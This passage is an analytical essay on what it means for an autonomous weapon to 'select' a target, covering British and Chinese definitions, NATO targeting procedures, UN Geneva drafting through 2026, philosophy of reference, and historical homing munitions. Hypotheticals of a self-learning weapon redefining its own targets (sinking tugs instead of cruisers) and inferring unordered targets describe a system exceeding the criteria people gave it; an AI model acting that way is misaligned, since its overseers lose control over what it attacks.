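On the most permissive view, the officer chose the ship by naming its class, and a machine selects a target only if it works out for itself what kind of thing to attack or what the attack is meant to achieve.

No government seems to have stated the view in exactly those words. Britain and China came closest, with definitions of autonomous weapons that set a much higher threshold than the American or ICRC definitions. The British and Chinese thresholds also differ from each other.

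### British doctrine

The UK Ministry of Defence distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones in Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2 (2017), its guide to unmanned aircraft. An automated system responds to its sensors by following "a predefined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and what it perceives to bring about a desired state, and it can decide between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. The ministry expected such an aircraft's overall activity to be predictable, but not necessarily each action.

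By this test, a missile searching the box of sea is only automated, because it follows a predefined rule when it compares a radar return with a stored signature. The ministry warned that manufacturers often call a system autonomous when the British armed forces would not. It also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Such weapons did not exist, it said, and were unlikely to "for many years, if at all".

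In April 2018 British diplomats in Geneva applied similar reasoning to Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. According to Sari, they said Phalanx can detect a target using parameters that its controller has specified, but can't both detect and select one by its own reasoning. This argument would apply even if nobody had to authorise the gun to fire. Britain had earlier conceded, in a statement quoted by Article 36 (2015), that people don't acquire the gun's targets, but had defended Phalanx on the ground that a person has to authorise the weapon's release.

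This view would also cover much more sophisticated machines. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) describes an underwater vessel, then under development, with sonar, torpedoes and a register of ships. The vessel would compare its sonar readings with the register to tell military ships from civilian ones, and would hold back or divert its torpedoes if the ship was civilian. This recognition task is difficult, but people compiled the register, so the vessel would still be following their rules.

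### China's list

China's position paper of April 2018 listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. It is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It also kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios, or targets", as worded in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. The fifth feature is "evolution", meaning that it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expect.

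Of the five features, only evolution bears directly on who chooses. Delegates in Geneva that month worried that a machine able to teach itself might redefine its targets. Suppose a weapon sent after cruisers learns that sinking tugs traps the cruisers in port, and starts sinking tugs. It has then set a criterion that nobody gave it, even if someone could have switched it off. The fourth feature, killing regardless of the target, conflicts with selection because such a weapon isn't selecting a target. A weapon with all five features is hard to picture, since it would have to learn from its surroundings and then ignore them when it killed.

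Lawfare called the characterisation very narrow. That April, China told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. The narrowness was useful, because a ban on using weapons with all five features would have restricted any armed force very little. In a later working paper, China (2022) gave the same list as the basic characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. This implies a weapon can be autonomous without them, so the list no longer defines autonomy.

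### The case for a high threshold

When someone sets a thermostat to 19 degrees, the person decides how warm the house should be, and the thermostat compares the room's temperature with that number. A seeker that compares a radar return with a signature does the same thing in more steps, and it is hard to say how many comparisons would amount to a choice. Delegates in Geneva asked in 2018 whether machines decide anything or merely respond to set inputs, and whether the complexity of the process makes any difference. On this view, complexity makes no difference until the machine sets the criteria itself.

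Some critics of the view agree that machines don't choose. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood (2026) write that machines only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a sense that matters to ethics or law. But they also define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage targets", so in their usage a machine can select something without choosing it. Anyone who argues that machines don't select because they don't choose has to show that "select" and "choose" mean the same thing.

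Ordinary speech supports the view less than the thermostat example suggests. If you send someone to the market for a ripe melon, they choose the melon, even though you set the criterion. Sari's account of selecting, as a choice between alternatives, does not require the selector to have written the criteria either. A defender could reply that the shopper has to judge what counts as ripe, while a seeker only applies a threshold. That may well be right, but then choosing differs from executing because it involves judgment, regardless of who wrote the criteria.

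A mousetrap or a pressure mine may have a victim that nobody chose. So even if the missile chose nothing, it doesn't follow that the officer chose the ship.

The most practical argument for this view is that it keeps people responsible. If the missile only carries out a choice, nobody can excuse a bad strike by blaming the missile, and whoever set the criteria has to answer for it. This is a good result, but it is also compatible with views on which the weapon selects its targets. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats a sentry gun that fires at anything moving as selecting its own targets, and still calls the operator a better candidate for blame than the gun. The ICRC likewise holds people accountable for strikes in which it considers the weapon to have selected the target.

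The person who wrote the criteria may also be the wrong person to blame. Engineers might have compiled a weapon's library of radar signatures years earlier, so that the officer only picked an entry from it. Taken literally, the view would attribute the choice at least partly to a programmer who had never heard of the strait. A defender would presumably say that the officer adopts the description by using it. That seems reasonable, but it makes the officer responsible for deciding to use the weapon, which nobody disputes.

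### A class with nothing in it

Lundgren and Wood call this sort of definition the "demanding view". They object, among other things, that nobody should define a thing so that it doesn't exist. They say the British definition was apparently designed for a political aim, since it let the government reject autonomous weapons without giving anything up. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) had made much the same complaint, that the British pledge placed no limit on building weapons with increasing autonomy. A House of Lords committee asked for a definition the same as, or similar to, the one used in the rest of the world, but the government refused to change its own.

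The objection also applies outside Britain. According to Sari, the usual working assumption is that autonomous weapons don't define their own sets of targets. On the demanding view, hardly any of the weapons that diplomats have spent years discussing would count as selecting targets. Speaking in Geneva for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), Noel Sharkey warned against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI" and away from the urgent issues.

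This criticism seems decisive against British policy, but it is weaker against where the line falls. A definition can be correct even if nothing meets it, as with a perpetual motion machine, and perhaps no machine yet chooses anything. But Lundgren and Wood judge definitions mainly by how useful they are, and by that standard a definition that nothing meets has a serious fault, because nobody can use it to decide which of today's weapons needs a closer review or when a machine should stop and ask.

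Their other objection is that a weapon which learns in the field almost certainly couldn't pass the legally required tests, because it might later alter the program the testers examined. If the definition requires learning, it makes every autonomous weapon unlawful and so settles the argument over a ban in advance. Their main example is a 2022 definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who describe an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal and "may also" be able to change its own rules.

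The argument that a machine can't be tested if it can rewrite itself works well against China's "evolution". It works less well against Taddeo and Blanchard, whose definition requires a machine to change its internal states but makes changing its rules optional. An internal state can be a missile's running estimate of where a ship is, and updating that estimate doesn't make the missile impossible to test. The British definition doesn't mention learning. Testers would still have trouble with a system whose individual actions they couldn't predict, because they would have to judge how well it interpreted orders it had never received before, but this is a different problem from testing a machine that may have rewritten itself since the test.

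### The softer British wording

The ministry began to loosen its position in May 2018, in a concept note on human-machine teams. According to Article 36, the note accepted that even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous in technical contexts, but kept the old definition for ethical and legal contexts, where autonomy implies agency. It also suggested that "autonomy" was more useful as a term for a relative ability to accomplish a task. A mousetrap could then be autonomous in the technical sense but not in the ethical or legal one. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves open which sense matters when someone is deciding what a weapon may do.

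In 2022 the ministry replaced the doctrine with a version that Lundgren and Wood describe as less strict, though the new version repeated that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop them. The government's new policy on AI in defence, published the same year, rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. That wording bases the limit on human involvement and presupposes that a weapon could select a target. By 2023 the government was warning, in the United Kingdom's *Characterization of LAWS*, that focusing on definitions risked "drawing arbitrary lines".

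The Geneva group has moved further from the permissive view. Its June 2026 draft, which Sari sets out, provides that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human has determined the characteristics of its potential targets.

### Keeping the strait closed

Defenders of the high threshold can reply that a future system could meet it. Suppose an officer orders a system to keep a strait closed. The system works out that mines are the main thing keeping it closed, so enemy minesweepers are the main threat and it should sink them, though nobody mentioned minesweepers. It has interpreted an intent, compared courses of action and formed its own description of what to attack, which is nearly what British doctrine described in 2017.

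Sari doubts that a deployed weapon can yet do all of this. It would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, access to the same networks, and an ability to judge sources that current machine learning can't reliably replicate. The threshold is easier to reach in software, where an AI agent told to free up some space can work out which files to delete. Some systems already meet the threshold if "understanding" intent means acting sensibly on a broad instruction, but none do if it means understanding as a morally responsible person does. The first reading is more useful because someone can compare the order with what the system did and check whether minesweepers appeared in the order.

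It isn't always clear who wrote the description of a target. An engineer may train recognition software on photographs of rocket launchers instead of writing down what a launcher looks like. If every launcher in the photographs is under a camouflage net, the software may learn to respond to nets, and the weapon may hit a farm lorry parked under one. A defender of this view would say the weapon made a mistake in carrying out a human order to hit launchers. That seems fair, but no person wrote the test the software applied to the lorry.

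Another problem is that an aim is itself a kind of description. The order to close the strait could be read as an order to attack whatever is keeping it open. If the officer chose every cruiser by writing "cruiser", it is unclear why the officer did not also choose the minesweepers by giving this order.

Probably the best answer is that two machines with good sensors should agree on which ships fit the same description. If they are given only the aim, one might reasonably attack minesweepers and the other tankers, so each machine settles something that the officer left open. The difference is one of degree, because an order to attack "any vessel that threatens the blockade" names a kind of target but leaves the machine much to work out.

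This answer also creates a problem for the permissive view in the box-of-sea case. If three cruisers are there, two missiles with the same profile would both identify all three as matches, but one might sink the first and the other the third, because the officer's description also left open which cruiser to hit.

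## The view that selection is shared out in stages, with no single line

Aurel Sari argues that people and machines each do part of the selecting, so the useful question is who does which part. Selecting means choosing between alternatives, and armed forces do that many times before they fire anything. Sari therefore thinks the views described so far are mistaken to assign selection to one party, either a person or a machine.

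### How NATO narrows the pool

His main evidence is the joint targeting cycle, NATO's procedure for deciding what to attack. Suppose sixty vessels are in or near the officer's strait when an alliance operation begins. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, approves the target sets, which are the broad categories of target that planners may consider. If it approves only warships and minelayers, the tankers and fishing boats are excluded before anyone has examined them individually.

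Intelligence staff then search for actual ships that belong to the approved sets, a stage called discovery. In target development, analysts work out what each ship is, where it is and how much it matters to the enemy. Ships that meet the standard go on a Candidate Target List. In quality control, staff then check that the intelligence is accurate and recent and that its sources are credible.

At validation, reviewers consider whether the ship is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. They can put it on the Joint Target List, or they can restrict or forbid attacks on it. Planners nominate ships from the Joint Target List for the coming period and rank them. The joint force commander approves this ranked list, called the Joint Prioritized Target List, which is an order to attack the targets on it. The crew sent to carry out the order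 must still make a positive identification by establishing that the ship in front of them is the one on the list.

By then the sixty vessels may be down to three. People have applied political, military, intelligence and legal tests along the way, and Sari's list of criteria also includes the alliance's public messaging and gender analysis. It would be hard to call any one of these steps the selection.

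But once the commander has approved the list, people have chosen a particular ship and the crew only has to find it, so anyone who wants a line could draw it there. Sari would presumably reply that the list refers to a file that staff may have compiled weeks earlier, and that only the crew can match that file to an actual ship. That is true, but it shows only that choosing the ship and finding it are separate jobs, and we can still say who chose it.

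### Targets that won't wait

Some targets turn up too late for this process. Staff may have known about a ship without being able to locate it, passed over it during planning, or never expected it. For these targets, NATO uses a compressed cycle called F2T2E2A, which stands for find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

Someone finds a contact, fixes what and where it is, and tracks it so that nobody loses it or confuses it with another. At the "target" step, a person with approval authority considers the rules of engagement and the likely damage to anything nearby, then approves or refuses an attack on that ship. After the strike, staff collect what intelligence they can and assess the result. The tests are much the same as in the longer cycle, but one small team may apply them in quick succession. In close combat there may be no time even for that, and the shooter makes the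 whole choice.

Sari thinks a weapon that searches for targets by itself resembles this compressed cycle much more than the long one. A missile in the box of sea finds a ship, fixes it and engages it, but no officer takes part in the "target" step. According to Sari, a match with the weapon's profile counts as both validation and approval. People may have done a great deal of work beforehand, but nobody considers the particular ship and approves an attack on it.

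### Who does which part

Software already does some of the work at headquarters. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, searches drone video and satellite images for objects of interest. According to Sari, no existing system runs the whole cycle. The usual counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that forces in Libya reportedly used against retreating troops in 2020. A UN panel credited it with a true "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari points out that this doesn't show that the weapon did its own target development, quality control or validation.

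The division of work can also change without a new weapon. The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb with software that recognises types of target. In standard use, the crew assigns each bomb a particular target before release. Its manufacturer, Rafael, lets customers set their own rules on whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack something else, and has said that it might add automatic selection of a second target. A customer could thus move from assigning a particular target to letting the bomb attack any target of that type in the area by changing its policy and upgrading the software.

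Sari then imagines such a bomb searching an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. People approve the two categories, build the profiles, decide how certain a match must be and write the ranking rules. The weapon finds vehicles, classifies and ranks them, divides its attack among them and tracks each one until impact.

In this example, people make all the choices about categories, and the weapon makes all the choices about individual vehicles. This division is surprisingly clean for a view that denies there is a single line. The many tasks fall into two groups, divided roughly where US policy draws the line.

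### The word "identify"

The negotiations in Geneva seem to support Sari, because diplomats have spent years failing to separate identifying a target from selecting one. Between 2014 and 2018, most of them treated identification as part of selection. But in 2019, the expert group's first agreed conclusion listed the two separately in the phrase "identification, selection or engagement of a target".

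The scope of the definition then depended on whether "or" or "and" joined the three stages. With "or", a weapon counts as autonomous if it does any one of them by itself, so a missile that only recognises its assigned ship might qualify. With "and", it has to do all three by itself, so a government could keep a weapon outside the definition by having a person click "approve" at one stage. In 2025 the delegations that wanted "and" cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although that conclusion uses "or".

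In August 2024 the group's draft wording was "identify, select and engage", plus a clause about supporting those tasks. By November this had become "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify" on the ground that "select" already included it. Some states objected that identifying and selecting were distinct phases. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, restored "identify" without the definition that the ICRC had proposed for it in September.

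Sari finds that delegates have used "identify" in at least five senses. In the case of the cruiser, it could mean:

- detecting that something is there;
- confirming that it is the very ship the officer chose;
- matching it to the profile of a class;
- building that profile before launch;
- judging that the ship is a lawful military objective.

Almost any homing missile can identify a ship if "identify" means detect, but probably no weapon can identify one in the legal sense. Sari thinks the word now mainly means matching something to a profile.

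He would return to "select and engage", reading "select" broadly enough to include identifying, and then examine which tasks people did before activation and which they left to the machine. This would end the argument over whether to use "and" or "or". But if people and machines always share the selecting, a definition of weapons that "can select" still has to specify how much of it the machine must do.

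The drafting history is weaker evidence for Sari's view than it looks. According to the chair's summary of a 2025 session, some delegations wanted a broad text without loopholes, while others feared restricting weapons they already used lawfully. Governments with different arsenals could therefore agree on how selection works and still disagree about which conjunction the text should use.

### Two views in one paragraph

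When the group restored "identify" in December 2025, it added subparagraph 1A, under which a weapon isn't excluded merely because a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The ICRC had proposed such a clause in September, reflecting its view that writing a target profile doesn't amount to choosing the targets that fit it.

In March 2026, after the complaints about homing missiles, a second sentence appeared in the subparagraph. By June it excluded any system for which the attackers, whether planners, commanders or crew, had chosen "the specific target or group of targets". This is very close to the test in the Pentagon's directive, and the United States had argued in 2025 for leaving such weapons out. On 31 August Spain's ambassador described the subparagraph as an agreement between "two diverging positions", one inclusive and the other an exclusion, according to the United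 Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The two sentences are compatible when the officer names one ship or a class of ships. They conflict when the officer orders a missile to sink one of five listed ships, because the five ships are both "a set of potential targets" and a "group of targets". Under the June wording, determining the first didn't exclude the missile from the definition, but determining the second did.

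Delegates spent much of 31 August on this overlap. The chair proposed "specific group of targets". Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had determined each member. Mexico wanted to delete "group of", so that the exclusion would not apply where people had only defined the set of targets from which the system would choose. The chair kept his word order, explaining that "group of specific targets" would treat the members as individual targets and make "group" superfluous. Under his wording, a person who picks a formation doesn't have to pick each vehicle in it. He also proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement, because some delegations worried about weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets.

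The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of one or more weapons and other technology working together. It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without its operator stepping in, and of causing death in doing so. The exclusion in 1A evidently survived, since the chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript refers to the "specific group of targets" in the paragraph's second sentence.

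Both camps could accept this. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft characterisation "workable and principled" in August and asked states not to narrow it. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is more critical. It points to networks in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere validates it and a third component fires. The components' jobs may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to say in advance what the weapon system consists of. This is also a problem for Sari's own approach, because nobody can settle beforehand who does which job if the jobs keep changing hands.

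On 21 November 2026, governments gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

### Definitions with slots

Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood would stop looking for one definition. They compare the task to defining a yellow Labrador, which a geneticist might define by its genes and a hunter by its job of retrieving birds. Neither definition is wrong, and the better one depends on who needs it.

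Lundgren and Wood therefore use their definition of an autonomous weapon as a base to which a drafter can add details. These include the level of autonomy, the functions in which the weapon has it, whether the weapon attacks people or objects, and whether it works in a swarm. Lundgren and Wood suggest using the steps of the compressed targeting cycle as the functions. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a person has identified than about one that finds a target and then hands the tracking to a person.

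This is a good way to describe weapons, and better than forcing a missile and a propaganda chatbot into one category, but it is less help in deciding where the line falls. Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a sliding scale, so their template has a blank for "level *n*", and whoever writes a rule still has to decide which level triggers it. The base definition also relies on "identify" and "select", so the dispute over what those words cover remains.

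### Control instead of selection

Another response is to set selection aside and consider whether people have enough control over what the machine does. The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in Geneva partly because it was vague. Lundgren and Wood cite Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, who calls it a "political concept" meant to get states negotiating. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

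Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if their actions come from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. They adapted this into two conditions for machines. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

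Suppose the officer fires at a tracked cruiser, and the cruiser surrenders while the missile is in the air. The officer now has a decisive reason not to sink it. If nothing can make the missile turn away, it fails the tracking condition, even though a person picked that ship. A missile in the box of sea that reliably broke off its attack for surrendering ships and nearby ferries would do better on tracking, although nobody had picked its target. Either case could meet or fail the tracing condition, depending on how well the officer understood the missile.

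Control and selection therefore don't always go together. Control may well matter more to someone deciding whether a weapon is acceptable, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right that a person pressing a button doesn't guarantee it. But we can't use their account to determine who chose the ship. It doesn't provide a sharp line either, since a machine can respond to more or fewer of its users' reasons.

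### Day, night and dusk

There can be a real distinction between carrying out a choice and making one even if selection has no sharp boundary. We can tell noon from midnight, though nobody can name the second at which day turns into night.

The argument that an officer can choose every tank in a valley, whenever it got there, usually works by small steps, but the same reasoning applied minute by minute would prove that midnight is day. It starts with an officer who picks one ship and so has chosen the target. Picking two ships is hardly different, nor is picking a flotilla of five instead of two, or a column of 200 vehicles instead of 199. Further steps lead to every tank that a drone photographed in a valley this morning, and then to every tank in the valley, whenever it got there. Since no step seems to make a difference, the argument concludes that the officer has chosen those tanks too.

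The last step is also a bigger change than it looks. The photographed tanks are a fixed list, so another tank that drives into the valley at noon isn't on it, whereas "every tank in the valley" includes that tank as soon as it arrives. A drone may be unable to tell a listed tank from the new one, but that is a problem with recognising tanks, not with which ones somebody picked.

Sari claims that selection has many parts, not that its boundary is vague. He holds that a weapon sent against one preselected target does no selecting at all, and he wants to keep the exclusion in 1A. If selection has many parts, "Who selected the target?" may be a poor question, but "Who settled which ship the missile would hit?" can still have a clear answer. Some cases are borderline, such as the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, but they don't make the tracked cruiser and the box of sea any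 harder to tell apart.

### Where a rule has to cut

A rule has to settle the cases between the clear extremes, because even if selection is a matter of degree, the decision to act is yes or no. A commander either launches a missile or doesn't, and an AI agent either deletes the file or stops to ask. The June 2026 draft called for an appropriate level of human judgment and control, depending on the context. Several delegations found this too vague, and Sari objects that it doesn't indicate which selection tasks an armed force may hand to a weapon.

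Lawmakers routinely draw precise lines through gradual changes. In US aviation rules, night begins at the end of evening civil twilight, when the centre of the sun is six degrees below the horizon. Darkness falls gradually, so the figure is partly a convention, but an equally precise rule that started night at three in the afternoon would be useless to pilots. Drafters could define a "specific group of targets" in the same way, with a maximum number of vehicles and a maximum time since anyone last saw them. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but that is no objection as long as they fall within the range where it is unclear whether a group still counts as specific.

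Breaking selection into stages also lets drafters set several limits instead of one. The December 2025 draft already did some of this. It called on states to make sure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, so that humans still write the criteria. It also called for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, which leave less to be decided at the final match. None of these limits requires deciding who selected the ship. But that must be decided before applying a rule that covers only targets the machine picked, such as the Pentagon's senior review or a requirement that an agent ask first.

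## Does choosing a description choose whatever fits it? Homing weapons

The permissive view requires that whoever chooses a description has also chosen each thing that fits it. If that is right, an officer who orders a missile to sink any cruiser in a given area of sea has chosen the cruiser it sinks, even if that ship was still in harbour when the officer gave the order. On the other three views, this claim is false. Philosophers of language debated a similar question in the 1950s and 1960s about what it takes to want, hunt or talk about one particular thing.

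### Wanting a certain sloop

In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), the logician W. V. Quine pointed out that "I want a sloop" has two meanings. The speaker may want a particular sloop, perhaps one for sale in the next harbour, or may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Quine called the first sense relational, because it relates the speaker to an actual boat, and the second notional. "Hunting lions" has the same two senses. A sportsman in Africa is usually after lions in general, but if a lion has escaped from a circus, he may be after that particular one.

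The two senses differ in where "there is" goes. In the relational sense, there is a sloop that I wish to have. In the notional sense, I wish that there were a sloop that I had. Quine thought the obvious way to write the relational sense in logical notation was faulty and spent much of the paper repairing it, but he kept the distinction.

Orders have the same two senses. With the tracked cruiser, the officer ordered the missile to hit a particular ship. With the box of sea, the officer ordered it to hit a cruiser, but no particular one. *One of these* is a mixture, because the officer picked a particular flotilla but no ship within it. That explains why Gubrud and the defenders of the US directive can both sound right about flotillas. *Bring about this result* is entirely notional, since the officer hasn't even asked for a ship to be hit.

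An order to sink any cruiser in the box also differs from an order to sink every cruiser there. If the officer orders every cruiser sunk and enough missiles are fired to do it, the missiles have to recognise cruisers but don't have to settle which ones to spare. The order is still notional, and the officer may never have heard of the ships. A single missile facing three cruisers also has to settle which one to hit, although the description is the same. "Delete anything I haven't opened for a year" is an "every" order, so an agent that gets the dates right doesn't have to choose between old files.

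Someone can pick out a particular thing without knowing what it is. In Quine's example, Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a respectable grey-haired man at the beach, and would deny that this man is a spy. The two are the same man, Ortcutt, but Ralph doesn't know that. Similarly, an officer could choose to attack a radar contact while intending to spare the hospital ship that left port that morning, without realising that the contact is that ship. The officer would have made a terrible choice, but would still have chosen a particular target, and the US test would be satisfied.

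### The book on the table

Keith Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) draws a related distinction between two uses of phrases such as "Smith's murderer". Someone who uses the phrase referentially has a person in mind, such as the defendant at the murder trial, and uses the description to get others to think of that person. A name would work as well. Someone who finds Smith's body and says "Smith's murderer is insane" uses the phrase attributively, to talk about whoever murdered Smith.

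Donnellan gives the example of the order "Bring me the book on the table." Suppose the speaker has a certain book in mind, but it is beside the table. A helper can fetch it and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant, and it may well be. Now suppose the speaker has only heard that somebody put a book on an antique table where nothing should be put. If there is no book on that table, nobody can obey the order, and the speaker could not have meant any other book.

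This suggests testing an order by asking whether something could fit the description and still be the wrong target. If the officer ordered a strike on the tracked cruiser, a second cruiser of the same class is the wrong ship. If the officer picked a flotilla, any cruiser in it will do, but a cruiser outside it is wrong. If the order was to strike any cruiser in the box of sea, no cruiser there can be the wrong one, although sinking it may still be unwise or illegal. The order to close the strait doesn't describe a ship, so we can only check whether the strait is closed.

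An officer can expect a particular ship and still fail the test. Donnellan imagines that everyone believes Jones killed Smith, and that a speaker argues from the brutality of the crime that whoever did it must be insane. If the killer turns out to be someone else, the speaker can still claim to have been right. Similarly, an officer may be almost sure that only one particular cruiser will enter the box, yet set the missile to sink any cruiser there. If a different one arrives, sinking it will still satisfy the officer's instruction.

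Donnellan's closest parallel to that late arrival is a 1960 prediction that the Republican candidate for president in 1964 would be a conservative. The candidate turned out to be Barry Goldwater, so the description fit only him. But Donnellan denies that the speaker was talking about Goldwater, because that would mean people could refer to someone without knowing it. Likewise, the officer didn't choose the cruiser that sails into the box after ninety minutes, even though it fits the officer's description.

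A defender of the permissive view could object that choosing isn't the same as referring. A woman who leaves her house to "my eldest grandchild living at my death" has arguably chosen who gets it, even if that grandchild hasn't been born when she signs the will, and her executor certainly hasn't chosen. An order to sink the longest ship in the box at noon would work much the same way. The officer's words and the ships present would together determine the target, and the missile would only measure. I think this is the best case for the permissive view, and it shows that an object can be settled without anybody having picked it. But it depends on a description that fits exactly one thing, and "any cruiser" may fit several.

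Governments disagree about whether an attacker must have a particular object in mind. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States summarised draft articles it had proposed with six allies, under which commanders must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives. The word "potential" seems to allow the notional kind of intention. Sari reads the existing law more strictly, citing the war crimes case against Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general. The appeals judges in that case held that the zone in which an attack took place did not make it lawful, and that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case.

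### The same missile in two seas

A seeker can only match a profile, so when an officer intends to hit a particular ship, the crew needs that ship to be the only match in the acquisition basket. How likely that is depends heavily on the surroundings, as a simple model with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose the officer fires at a cruiser last seen 30 minutes before the missile arrives. At 30 knots, the cruiser could have gone up to 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it is somewhere in a circle of about 707 square nautical miles. Assume the seeker can search the whole circle, always detects the cruiser, and is equally likely to hit any ship there that fits its target profile. If *n* other ships in the circle fit the profile, the chance of hitting the cruiser is 1/(*n* + 1).

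The officer doesn't know *n*, but may know how many ships are usually in the area. If ships are scattered independently and the circle holds *m* others on average, *n* follows a Poisson distribution. Averaging 1/(*n* + 1) over that distribution gives a chance of (1 − e^(−*m*))/*m*. With one other qualifying ship per 1,000 square miles, *m* is about 0.71 and the chance is 0.72. With one per 200 square miles, *m* is about 3.5 and the chance falls to 0.27.

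A more recent sighting helps a great deal, because the area grows with the square of the time:

| Time since the cruiser was last seen | One other qualifying ship per 1,000 square miles | One per 200 square miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 15 minutes | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 30 minutes | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Real ships cluster in convoys and shipping lanes, and a real seeker may favour the first or largest echo it meets. A more detailed profile would also reduce *m*, since a ferry counts only if the seeker would accept it. But the model is good enough to separate what the officer ordered from how much that choice determines the result. In both seas, the officer ordered a strike on one cruiser, and a hit on any other ship is a mistake. The seas differ in how much the officer's choice determines which ship is hit. The choice affects only where the circle is, so once the seeker switches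 on, the intended cruiser is no more likely to be hit than any other qualifying ship inside it.

The seeker's instruction is always, in effect, to hit any target of a given kind in the search area. The crew makes this an instruction to hit one particular target by ensuring that the area is small enough, or empty enough, to contain only one match.

### Torpedoes that followed noise

In 1943 both sides in the Battle of the Atlantic began using torpedoes that steered towards sound. The German T5, which U-boats first used in quantity that September, homed on the propeller noise of the escort ships hunting them. A U-boat commander typically fired at a particular escort that the crew had seen or heard, but the torpedo could not distinguish that escort from another ship making a similar noise.

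The loudest propellers nearby might be the U-boat's own, so the torpedo's designers kept it from homing for the first 400 metres or so. Commanders also had instructions to dive to about 60 metres after a shot from the bow and to keep silent after a shot from the stern. Historians have suspected that a few U-boats lost that winter were sunk by their own torpedoes, but this is hard to establish when a submarine disappears with its whole crew.

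American aircraft dropped a homing torpedo, the Mark 24, where a submarine had just dived. It circled and listened for noise. If it rose above a depth of about 12 metres during a chase, it went back to circling so that it wouldn't hit a surface ship. So its working description of a submarine was something noisy and fairly deep.

These precautions served the same purpose as tactics for managing the acquisition basket do under the current US directive. Allied escorts soon began adding decoys to the basket by towing noisemakers called Foxers. These were louder than the ship's propellers, so a T5 could work exactly as designed and still chase the Foxer instead of the ship.

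### The ship behind the chaff

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard jets fired two Exocet missiles at a radar contact among the British ships north-east of the islands. The pilots hoped to hit an aircraft carrier. An Exocet flies to its target's expected position, then switches on a radar seeker to find it. British warships fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that look like a ship on radar. The missiles passed the warships and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship with no chaff of its own, killing twelve men.

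British accounts generally hold that the missiles first headed for the frigate *Ambuscade*. If so, there were two separate mistakes. The pilots were wrong about what the contact was, but they had still picked it out. Similarly, in one of Donnellan's examples, someone at a party can ask about a particular man by calling him the man drinking a martini, even though his glass contains water. The missiles then hit a different ship, which the pilots hadn't picked.

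That assumes the pilots meant to hit only that particular contact. If their real aim was to hit any large British ship, the *Atlantic Conveyor* fitted that description, and it was carrying helicopters and stores that the British badly needed. The radar picture and the damage to the ship would have been the same with either aim.

### Search patterns and laser spots

The US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk, which entered service in the early 1980s, could fly about 250 nautical miles. At 500 knots that takes half an hour, as in the model. The target could move a long way in that time, so the missile could fly a search pattern, using a radar seeker and a receiver that detected ships' radars. A crew might know roughly where a Soviet warship had been, and the missile would identify which ship in the area matched the description.

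The Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. The usual explanations are that the Soviet fleet was no longer much of a threat and that crews had trouble knowing what else would be in the area when the missile arrived. The second explanation means that *m* was too high, because the missile could fly beyond the area where its users knew where things were.

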